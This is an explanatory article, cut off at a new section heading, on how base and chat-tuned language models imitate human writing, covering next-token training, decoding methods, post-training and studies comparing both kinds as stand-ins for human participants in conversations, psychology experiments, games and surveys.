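# Base models and chat-tuned models: how language models imitate human writing and where the imitation breaks down

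## How a text predictor comes to write like a person, and what chat tuning changes

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Developers first train the program on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. They then usually train it further to answer users as an assistant. This produces a chat-tuned model, which papers also call "instruction-tuned" or "aligned". The models behind public chatbots are chat-tuned. Base and chat-tuned models both write fluent prose, but they differ from human writing in different ways. Much of the difference comes from what the training rewarded and how software turns the model's probabilities into text.

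### Predicting the next token

The entries in the vocabulary are tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the large DeepSeek-V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and learned from more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.

Take a very short document, "It rained today", and count each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "It" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, gives "rained" 0.05 once it has "It", and gives "today" 0.5 once it has "It rained". The probability of the whole document is the product, 0.005. Log loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the three numbers:

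log loss = (1.61 + 3.00 + 0.69) / 3 ≈ 1.77

A model that gave every token that actually came next a probability of 1 would score 0. Training lowers the score. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, usually billions of them) to give slightly more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The next token is the only target, and nobody labels the sentences as true, false, kind or well made.

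Training a model to predict the next word leads to human-like writing because the loss is lowest when the model gives each word, even a rare one, the same probability that people do. Suppose that people who have written "It rained" go on with "today" in 50% of cases, "all" (as in "all day") in 30%, "heavily" in 15% and "frogs" in 5%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.14 on the next word. A model that gives 97% to "today" and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of 2.32, because in half of cases the next word is one it considered very unlikely.

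This holds in general. Expected log loss is the sum of two parts: the unpredictability of the human text itself, which no model can change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, a measure of how far the model's distribution Q lies from the data's distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

In the example, the second part is 2.32 − 1.14 = 1.18 for the overconfident model and 0 for the other. The formula weights each term by P, the frequency in human text, so the heavy penalties are for giving too little probability to things people write. If a person wrote something the model had given zero probability, the loss would be infinite. Training therefore pushes a base model to leave some probability for misspellings, bad arguments and cranky opinions, since people write those too.

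Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, draw out what this means for dialogue. Write c for the text so far, u for the next utterance, and z for the state of whoever is speaking: their beliefs, mood and aims. Then the distribution of human utterances is a mixture over possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

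The training text does not state z, but a model that can narrow it down from the context will predict the next words better and so have a lower loss. Inferring the topic and genre helps in the same way. The word "frogs" should get a probability near zero in a rain gauge log, but well above 5% in a newspaper column on freak weather. Next-token training thus rewards any internal machinery that helps identify the kind of document and the kind of person writing it, although theorists disagree about how to describe the resulting predictor. Kang and colleagues call the match with human writing an idealised limit, because it requires a representative body of text and training that has converged, and no real model quite meets either condition.

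### Turning probabilities into text

The trained model only outputs probabilities for the next token. To produce text, separate software picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. For example, the software might first pick "It". The model then computes probabilities for what follows "It", and the software might pick "rained". Ordinary decoding has no step for removing a bad choice, so every token becomes part of the input for predicting all later ones.

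How the software picks each word greatly affects the text it writes. The table shows each word's chance of following "It rained" under the common methods, with percentages rounded.

| Next token | Pure sampling | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| today | 50% | 100% | 68% | 38% | 53% |
| all | 30% | 0% | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| heavily | 15% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
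| frogs | 5% | 0% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

Pure sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes the same text every time it gets the same prompt. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1 before drawing. A T below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, approaching greedy decoding as T nears zero, while a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p. Here, with p at 90%, "today" and "all" total only 80%, so the method also keeps "heavily", which brings the total to 95%. It then discards "frogs" and rescales the rest.

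The discarded tail matters more in a real vocabulary than in the four-word example because it is much longer. If 128,000 tokens each had a probability of one in a million, they would make up nearly 13% of the total, and pure sampling would produce one of them about every eighth token. Top-p sampling is designed to cut off this tail, but it also removes some of the rare, apt choices that people make. Of the methods in the table, only pure sampling preserves the distribution that training produced, so bad text under greedy decoding does not by itself show that the probabilities were bad.

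Another limit is the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Text further back has no effect on the next token. Developers usually train on short sequences first, because long ones take more compute, and lengthen them later. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes extending the window of the Olmo 3 models, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek began training its V4 models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and ended at one million.

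A model with a large context window may not use all of it well. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding or counting items in a long input. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 96.1 on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 79.7 at about 65,000. Training on shorter sequences can also damage this skill. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the Super model scored 33.5 on the million-token version of RULER after a round of such training, and 81.0 after a further 9 billion tokens of long-sequence training.

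### The same question, continued by a base model and a chat-tuned model

Several kinds of document could begin with the line "Why does my bread not rise?", so a base model can continue it in several ways. The line might be the first entry in a list of baking questions, probably followed by "Why is my crust so pale?" It might be the title of a forum post, followed by a description of the oven, complaints about the yeast and thanks in advance. It might also be the heading of a paragraph explaining the effects of dead yeast and cold kitchens. Repeated sampling from the base model will produce all of these, while a chat-tuned model will nearly always answer the person who asked.

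Chat-tuned models have the opposite problem when someone wants a continuation. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes two collections of machine-written English and Czech, built to match existing collections of human texts by giving models the openings of the originals. Base models needed only the opening, but chat-tuned models also needed an explicit request for a long continuation. Without it, they tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it.

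A base model can still hold a conversation if the conversation is part of a document. The usual method is to give it a transcript. An opening sentence explains that a helpful bot is talking with a human, the human's question follows under a speaker label, and the text stops just after the bot's label, so the most probable continuation is the bot's reply. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025), a post on a programmer's blog, reports a small trial of this method, using greedy decoding and a request for a synonym of "bright". All four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, failed. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, alternated the two speaker labels with nothing between them; the next size up offered "bright" itself; and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, wrote rows of question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer base model with 600 million parameters, wrote a passable but clumsy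 answer about brightness and illumination.

The model then wrote the human's next question and answered that too. Next-token training doesn't teach a base model to take only one speaker's role, so it keeps writing both parts unless the software stops it at the speaker label. The blogger attributes Qwen's success mainly to the size and quality of its training data, which had 36 trillion tokens compared with perhaps 10 billion for GPT-2. But one prompt and one decoding method are weak evidence for this. Qwen may instead have succeeded because it saw a great many chatbot transcripts in training, and the contents of recent training data give this explanation some support.

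The transcript has to be in ordinary text. Chat-tuned models receive conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker begins and ends. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that prompts in this layout made Qwen3-1.7B-Base write gibberish, so the researchers had to use plain text for the base model and the template for its chat-tuned counterpart. Comparisons of base and chat-tuned models are often flawed because the prompt format differs as well as the training.

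### Post-training: demonstrations, preferences, reinforcement learning

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after next-token pretraining. The recipes differ, but the standard outline has three steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, put them into the chat template and train the model to predict the responses. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, explains that the loss is the same as before, except that the training program masks it on the user's instruction. Only the response tokens count, so from here on the model learns to write one side of the conversation.

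The second step trains the model on preferences between two responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has judged one response better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. The Olmo 3 pipeline does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from these pairs. Other developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then use its scores in later training.

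In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A program can score mathematics solutions by checking the answers, but for responses a program can't check, such as a letter of condolence, developers have relied on reward models trained on human ratings. For V4, DeepSeek replaced these reward models with the model itself, which grades such responses against written criteria and learns to grade better through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for it.

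The second and third steps change the training target to responses that score well, regardless of how often they appear in human text. Nothing in the score rewards the model for also producing the rarer things people might have written, which is one reason preference training concentrates answers on a few favourites. Kang and colleagues use their mixture formula to describe the change from a base model, where the inferred speaker depends on the context, to a chat-tuned model, where the personality is largely the same in every context.

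They also measured it on seven matched pairs of open models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. If a model has captured the distribution of human replies, its entropy (its uncertainty over its own text) should be close to its log loss on what people wrote. For the base models the two numbers were nearly equal. The chat-tuned models had very low entropy on their own text and were much worse at predicting the human replies. Equal numbers do not prove a good match, since a poor model can be equally uncertain about all text, but the gap that appears in the chat-tuned model of each pair is hard to explain except by the post-training.

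### Learning from human text, continuing one's own

No sampling method removes exposure bias, which *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) defines as the problem that a model may perform poorly once the text it has to continue diverges from the data it learned on. During pretraining, the text before each prediction always comes from the training documents, however bad the model's last prediction was. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If a document reads "It rained heavily" and the model put most of its probability on "today" after "It rained", the next prediction still follows "It rained heavily". When the model writes, it has to continue its own text. If it has sampled "frogs", it must continue "It rained frogs", a beginning for which it has had little training, and a slightly odd continuation makes the next beginning odder still.

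How much this matters is disputed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes a test in which researchers trained a model on Wikipedia articles and gave it 100-word beginnings of four kinds: real articles, the model's own samples, real articles with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random. The model wrote fairly good samples from the shuffled beginnings, which should have led to badly distorted text if errors simply piled up. Even the random words led to continuations with basic language structure. So a model can recover, at least over short distances. The comparison was qualitative, though, and a model that recovers its grammar after shuffled words does not necessarily keep to a subject. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measures whether errors grow with length by comparing the smallest GPT-2 with a fine-tuned copy that stands in for the true distribution of text.

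The same mismatch appears in a very recent system, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models. To write faster, they use a small extra component that guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model then accepts or rejects the guesses. In standard training, the component works from internal states computed on real text, but in use it works increasingly from states it has produced itself. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the discrepancy compounds with each further guess, and the main model accepts fewer of the later ones. For the larger model, NVIDIA mixed the component's own states into the training, and acceptance improved. Although this example concerns the extra component rather than the main model, it clearly shows the effect and its natural remedy.

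Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both apply that remedy to the main model, because they train it on text it has just written. A chat-tuned model has therefore been trained to continue its own output, while its base version mostly has not. If this account is right, some failures of long generated text should be worse in base models, even though base models are closer to human writing one token at a time.

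### Which base models are public, and what they have already read

To separate the effects of chat tuning from those of prediction, researchers need both the base and chat-tuned versions of the same model, and a fair number of base models are available. NVIDIA has released base checkpoints of Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion parameters) and Lightning (30 billion), and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) accompanies a base model with 550 billion. Olmo 3 has public base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and openly available training data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Among smaller models, *Puro-2B* (2026) includes SmolLM3-3B-Base and MiniCPM5-1B-Base in its comparisons.

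Some studies can compare models at each stage of tuning. *Coopshift* (2026), on cooperation between models, uses 21 public checkpoints, with a base, a fine-tuned and a fully aligned version from each of seven lineages. However, Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has no released base. Such comparisons also leave out the strongest closed models, and results on open pairs may not carry over to them.

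Defining "base" is now a harder problem. The usual definition, which *Position* also adopts, is a model that has had pretraining but no post-training. But pretraining often ends with a shorter stage on selected data, called mid-training, and developers now put assistant-style material there. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training mix includes instruction data and worked reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. In a trial on an intermediate version of the mix, including this material raised the average score on base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7.

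The Olmo team left the chat template's special tokens out of the base model's training data. When it tried including them, the model kept emitting them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A template in ordinary text lowered the score only slightly, to 46.02. A base model that does not recognise the chat markers may therefore still have been trained on plenty of chat.

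Olmo 3 is unusual mainly in how fully its makers document this. The mid-training pool for its predecessor, OLMo 2, held 17 billion tokens of instruction data from the FLAN collection, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). NVIDIA included synthetic questions and answers, and data in the style of fine-tuning demonstrations, in the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) was trained partly on one of NVIDIA's public data sets of this kind, and fine-tuning data on mathematics, code and general subjects make up 6.7% of its training mix. For V4, DeepSeek filtered batches of auto-generated pages out of its web data, then used mid-training to add records of software agents at work.

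NVIDIA made the Nemotron 3.5 bases by training existing base models for another trillion tokens each to match the probabilities of a larger model. For Lightning, the loss gave a weight of 0.9 to agreement with the larger model and 0.1 to predicting the actual next token. For Super, NVIDIA used a variant of reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model less for leaving out rare continuations than for writing ones the larger model would not. A model trained this way may still write much like people, but the argument that minimising log loss leads a model towards the human distribution no longer applies directly.

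Older models are useful for this reason. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares OLMo 2 with Pythia, a family of base models whose training text dates from before assistant transcripts existed in meaningful quantities. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base, and warns that nobody can rule out machine-written text in the training data of Llama or Mistral, two widely used open families. A model's documentation usually doesn't settle the question. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 that offered weights but little else, 23 gave the size of the training data in enough detail to satisfy the criterion, but none gave enough detail about its composition by subject area. When a recent base model of this sort starts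 writing like an assistant, an outsider usually cannot tell whether it inferred that an assistant transcript was likely or was simply trained on thousands of them.

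## Standing in for real people: Reddit replies and psychology experiments

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people, for example as simulated customers to test a chatbot or as participants in a trial run of a survey. Most use chat-tuned models, which are easy to instruct. But if next-token training moves a model towards the human distribution and post-training moves it away, the base model should be the better stand-in. Tests on public pairs of base and chat-tuned models mostly support this, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the task, and on some tasks the chat-tuned model does better.

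### Writing the next human turn

Kang and colleagues took real conversations, cut each one off just before a person's turn, and had every model write that turn eight times. They took 1,024 turns each from Reddit threads, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, the last two of which are logs of people talking to chatbots. Another 807 turns came from MultiWOZ, in which people look for restaurants and sights in Cambridge, and 306 came from DialOp, in which one person plans a trip with another's help.

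The base models received the transcript as plain text, ending with the next speaker's label, and software cut off their output where another label appeared. The chat-tuned models received the transcript inside a prompt with instructions to continue the conversation as the user and write nothing else.

DialOp gives the user, the person planning the trip, a private list of wishes. In one conversation, the list included outdoor seating because of Covid, and the helper opened by asking how the user was. In the user's role, the human and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the helper. The chat-tuned model said it was good, in town for the day, and looking for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the wishes in each turn. It counted 0.9 wishes per turn for humans, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for chat-tuned models.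 Part of the gap arises because the chat-tuned models tended to copy phrases from the list, which are easier to mark than the base models' paraphrases.

The mixture formula, which treats human replies as coming from many possible speakers, may explain why the two kinds of model differ. To write a reply, an ideal base model in effect picks a speaker who fits the conversation so far and then writes as that speaker. A short conversation fits a great many people, so eight samples will come from eight different speakers. Eight samples from a chat-tuned model, which has a more or less fixed personality, resemble eight replies from one person. Kang and colleagues point out that the base model's variation can look like an error. If the prompt gives only a speaker's age and home town, one sample may mention her children and the next may say she has none. Under the formula, these are two different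 women who both match the description. Anyone who wants a single consistent person has to add each new fact to the prompt or start with a long life story.

The researchers tested this by checking whether each model was as uncertain about its own replies as about human ones. They report perplexity, the exponential of log loss. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The table gives the Reddit results, with the base model before each arrow and its chat-tuned version after it. MAUVE measures how closely a model's replies as a whole resemble the human ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The Vendi score estimates how many of the eight replies differ in meaning.

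| Model pair | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on own replies | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 0.96 → 0.41 | 6.5 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.97 → 0.77 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
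| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 6.5 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

Kang and colleagues list seven pairs, but their result tables cover only these six and leave out Mistral 7B. Every base model predicted the human replies better than its chat-tuned version did, both here and in the other four collections, for a total of 30 comparisons.

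The size of the loss varied by model. Mistral Small lost little on Reddit, while the Qwen models became very confident in their own replies and very poor at predicting human ones. On WildChat, the chat-tuned Llama and Mistral models were less confident in their own replies than in the human ones.

The base models did not match people exactly either. On Reddit, perplexity was 22% to 61% higher on the base models' own replies than on the human ones, and on WildChat it was up to 2.5 times as high. Kang and colleagues describe this as near parity, which is generous. Base models therefore tended to write replies that were slightly too surprising. One likely cause is that pure sampling draws on the long tail of improbable tokens. On WildChat, long and repetitive prompts that users had pasted in may also have lowered the perplexity of the human text.

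A more serious problem is that the two kinds of model had different prompts, and the paper reports no run in which they had the same one. This may partly explain the enormous perplexities for Qwen3, whose chat-tuned versions can write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model gives a high probability to starting with its reasoning, it will give a low probability to a human comment in that position, even if it could predict well what people say on Reddit.

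### Comparing whole collections of replies

Perplexity is calculated token by token, and a reply can be plausible at every token yet unlike anything people write. Kang and colleagues argue that the obvious alternative, asking judges which of two replies came from a human, rewards the wrong thing. In one well-known test, judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time, which means they could tell the two apart but had the labels the wrong way round. A model that always gives the most human-sounding reply will beat real people on this test, because real people sometimes say odd things.

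MAUVE avoids this by comparing collections of replies. A separate model converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its content. An algorithm then pools the human and model replies and groups similar ones into clusters. Histogram P shows the fraction of all human replies that fall in each cluster, and histogram Q shows the same for the model's replies.

Suppose there are only two clusters, jokes and questions. People write equal numbers of each, but the model writes only questions. MAUVE compares both histograms with a blend of the two:

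R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

With λ at 0.5, a quarter of the blend is jokes. KL(P‖R), which rises when the model misses things that people write, is then 0.14. KL(Q‖R), which rises when the model writes things that people don't, is 0.29. As λ falls towards zero, the jokes disappear from the blend and KL(P‖R) grows without limit. The full calculation repeats this for the whole range of λ and converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c × KL), where c is a fixed constant. It then plots one set of numbers against the other and takes the area under the curve.

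The base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and both chatbot logs. The smaller Llama base model scored only 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat, though still higher than its chat-tuned version. The base models did much worse on the two task-based collections, scoring 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp. Both chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models slightly outscored their base versions on MultiWOZ. Smaller samples may explain some of the drop on these two collections, since the number of clusters can depend on the number of conversations.

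The calculation also leaves out the threads that the replies answer. If someone shuffled the human replies so that each one answered the wrong thread, the collection would still score 1. A score of 0.97 therefore shows that a base model produces roughly the right mix of replies, but it is little evidence that each reply fits its thread.

A test on MultiWOZ comes closer to measuring fit. A classifier labelled each turn by its function, such as requesting something, giving information or thanking, and the researchers compared how often people and models produced each sequence of up to three functions. For three-turn sequences, the base model was closer to people than its chat-tuned version in four of six pairs; the exceptions were the two Qwen2.5 pairs. For single turns, the chat-tuned version of the smaller Qwen3 was closer too. So the evidence that base models better match what people do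 next in a conversation is much weaker than the evidence on their wording.

### Letting a chat-tuned model choose among the drafts

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes write replies unrelated to the conversation, and that over a long context they can lose track of what the person wanted. They don't measure how often either happens. In one sample, after a chatbot had explained which model it was based on, the human asked, "What version are you", while the Mistral base model asked, "How can we make you the me?"

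Each model wrote only one turn after a real conversation, so the test also doesn't measure any exposure bias that builds up from turn to turn. A base model that does well on it could still drift if it had to play the user for an hour.

Both kinds of model also have too much knowledge, according to Kang and colleagues. A person who left school at 16 lacks knowledge that any large model has, and describing that person in the prompt doesn't remove it from the model. Base models make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do.

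They propose a "tandem" as a remedy. The base model writes several drafts of the next turn, and a chat-tuned model picks one and must copy it exactly, so the wording always comes from the base model. In one version, the chat-tuned model first writes a plan of what the person believes, wants and intends to do. In the other, it takes the first draft that passes every item on a checklist.

The results are mixed. On MultiWOZ, the tandem of Mistral Small's base model as the writer and the chat-tuned Qwen3 14B as the selector matched human three-turn sequences better than any single model did, with a MAUVE score of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the base model alone. But with Qwen3's base model as the writer, the MultiWOZ score fell from 0.71 to 0.40. On Reddit, the tandem with Mistral had a slightly lower MAUVE score than the base model alone (0.93 compared with 0.97) and a lower Vendi score (5.4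 compared with 6.2).

Kang and colleagues say that tandems achieved the best overall accuracy and diversity, but in their tables the base models score highest on diversity. Some loss of diversity is to be expected, because a selector that always takes the most fitting draft will discard some of the ill-fitting things that people really say. Diversity depends most on which model writes the drafts. When the chat-tuned Qwen3 chose among its own drafts, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was only 3.1 on Reddit.

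### Predicting what people do in experiments

A large study of psychology experiments removes the difference in prompts. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants that researchers assembled after a public call for data. Each transcript describes one participant's session in words, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen and every response.

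In one experiment, participants saw a string of letters and pressed E if it was an English word and R if it wasn't. One participant pressed E for "bloodshed" but R for "seaplane". A good model of people should assign some probability to that mistake. The researchers calculated each model's log loss on the responses alone, so predicting the instructions well didn't improve a model's score.

In the main comparison, the base and chat-tuned versions of each model received the same plain text. This was the better format for the chat-tuned models, because putting the text into a chat template made their predictions worse, especially Qwen3's.

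The base model did better in almost every direct comparison in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Binz and colleagues measure the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the values. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training on step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training that adds the ability to process images.

These effects are consistent but small, since even a d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the chat-tuned model would be higher than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A researcher who used a chat-tuned model to predict these experiments would usually have done slightly better with its base version.

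In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people, even though developers have generally been adding assistant-style text to pretraining. Heavier post-training is the obvious possible cause, but the study does not isolate its effect, and other families may show a different trend.

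#### More than overconfidence

One simple explanation is that post-training only makes a model more certain. Suppose 60% of people choose a safe bet and 40% a risky one. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a log loss of 0.67. If post-training raises the probability of the safe bet to 95%, the loss rises to 1.23, because the model now gives only 5% to the choice that 40% of people make. But the safe bet is still the model's most likely answer, so its accuracy stays at 60%.

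Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate on experiments with a fixed set of choices. Sharpening alone would raise their losses but leave accuracy unchanged, so post-training had changed some of the models' most probable answers. Sharpening may still account for part of the gap in log loss.

The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb, that base models learn these rules from human text, and that post-training then replaces them with correct methods. This explanation fits the pattern, but they don't test it directly.

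#### Descriptions of the participant, and a different kind of tuning

Many researchers try to make a model more humanlike by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The interview made almost no difference, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 across base and chat-tuned models. The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

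Models may still use such descriptions. By the middle of a session, the transcript already contains dozens of the participant's own choices, which probably predict the next one better than their age does. A description might help more with the first response of a session, or when no earlier responses are available.

Further training can also make a model more like people. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. It predicted people better on experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the usual loss from post-training. The harm therefore seems to come from what developers train models to do after pretraining, since training on human choices improves predictions.

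Most tasks in Psych-201 call for a key press, a rating or a choice between options. A model could be good at predicting which gambles people choose and still write stilted prose. The narrow range of responses may also be one reason the effects are so much smaller than on Reddit, where a model's comment can differ from a person's in length, tone, spelling and subject.

### Repeated games, and where chat-tuned models predict better

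The advantage of base models is much larger in games that last several rounds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open base and chat-tuned models on 10,050 decisions by real people. The players divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Their opponents were language models or strategies taken from a language model, though the players did not know this for certain.

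For each decision, a model read the game so far, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the available moves, such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the chat-tuned model in 22.

Those figures leave out about half of the comparisons. The researchers excluded a pair of models from a game if either put less than 80% of its probability on valid moves, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, the base models' lead was smaller but still clear, at 380 to 100.

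In the main comparison, base models got a plain transcript and chat-tuned models got a chat template, the usual format for each. When both got the same plain text, base models still won five times as often. When both got the chat template, which base models had never been trained on, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. The difference in format explains some of the original ratio of almost ten to one, but most of the base models' advantage remains without it.

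The differences behind these win counts were often substantial. In bargaining, the typical base model's correlation was 0.22 higher than its partner's among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and 0.36 higher among those with at least 14 billion. Even so, the base models were not good at predicting people in bargaining, haggling or the trust game, where no model reached a correlation of 0.5.

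They also depended on a rigid prompt that ended in the middle of a line of structured data, right where the decision had to come next. When the researchers replaced this ending with a looser one, such as "Answer:", the base models' total probability for valid moves dropped from about 90% to below 10%.

Chat-tuned models did better when the game had no history. In the first round, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in haggling and 30 to 23 in the trust game. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games. Chat-tuned models also did better on two other data sets without history. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on 2,416 games that people played only once, with a majority in all 12 types of game, and 62 of 90 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

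Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should behave and how they do. In one-off games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the game-theoretic equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The chat-tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and bluff, and a model trained on answers that raters approve of may give too little probability to such behaviour.

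The mixture formula suggests another reason. In the first round a base model has no information about the player, so it has to spread its probability over everyone who might be playing. After five rounds it has five pieces of evidence, and it may use them better than a chat-tuned model, whose estimate of the speaker changes less with the context. The two explanations are compatible, and Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from how the models represent the opponent, how they combine the history, or how unfamiliar long games are. Either way, the results on one-off games show that chat tuning hasn't erased what the model learned about human behaviour.

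### Estimating the answers of a crowd

Chat-tuned models win most clearly on a different task, predicting how a group's answers are distributed. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 data sets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks, and tested how well 45 models predicted these distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split across the possible answers scores 0, and anything worse than an even split is negative. If 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would not, a model that predicts 60% and 40% scores 50, because it is half as far from the truth as an even split. The published score uses the average distance for the whole data set instead of the distance for each question.

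Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed chat-tuned model from early 2025, scored highest on SimBench, with 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. The contrast with Psych-201 is sharpest for Qwen2.5 72B. Its base version predicted individual responses best in Psych-201 but scored only 13.3 on SimBench, while its chat-tuned version scored 27.6.

The likely reason is that the models gave their answers in different ways. For base models, the researchers took the probability of each answer as the predicted share of people who would give it. They asked chat-tuned models to estimate these shares and state them as percentages, because this worked much better for them than reading off their probabilities. A chat-tuned model can evidently estimate how people's answers would split and still give nearly the same answer each time it responds as one of them. Small models could not do this estimation.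 The chat-tuned OLMo 2 7B scored −21.4, far worse than an even split.

Hu and colleagues also found that chat tuning helped most on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, adding as much as 40 points across 13 model pairs. The gain shrank steadily as opinions became more divided and vanished at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 1 is an even split. For a question with two answers, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The base models did better on questions more divided than this. In a statistical breakdown of the overall effect, the narrowing of the models' answers accounted for a loss of 1.7 points and everything else for a gain of 6.5, probably mostly through better instruction-following.

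Here too, models did worse when given a description of a group. The five leading models, all chat-tuned, scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when predicting the answers of a particular group instead of the whole population. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

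Centaur and the ordinary chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B both did better than the base model, but the chat-tuned version scored 16.6 and Centaur 8.5. Chat tuning helped most where people agreed, whereas Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided opinion. Centaur's training on human choices made it better at predicting individual participants, but ordinary chat tuning did more to improve estimates of how a whole population would answer.

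## Random numbers, poems and stock answers: how chat tuning narrows a model's writing

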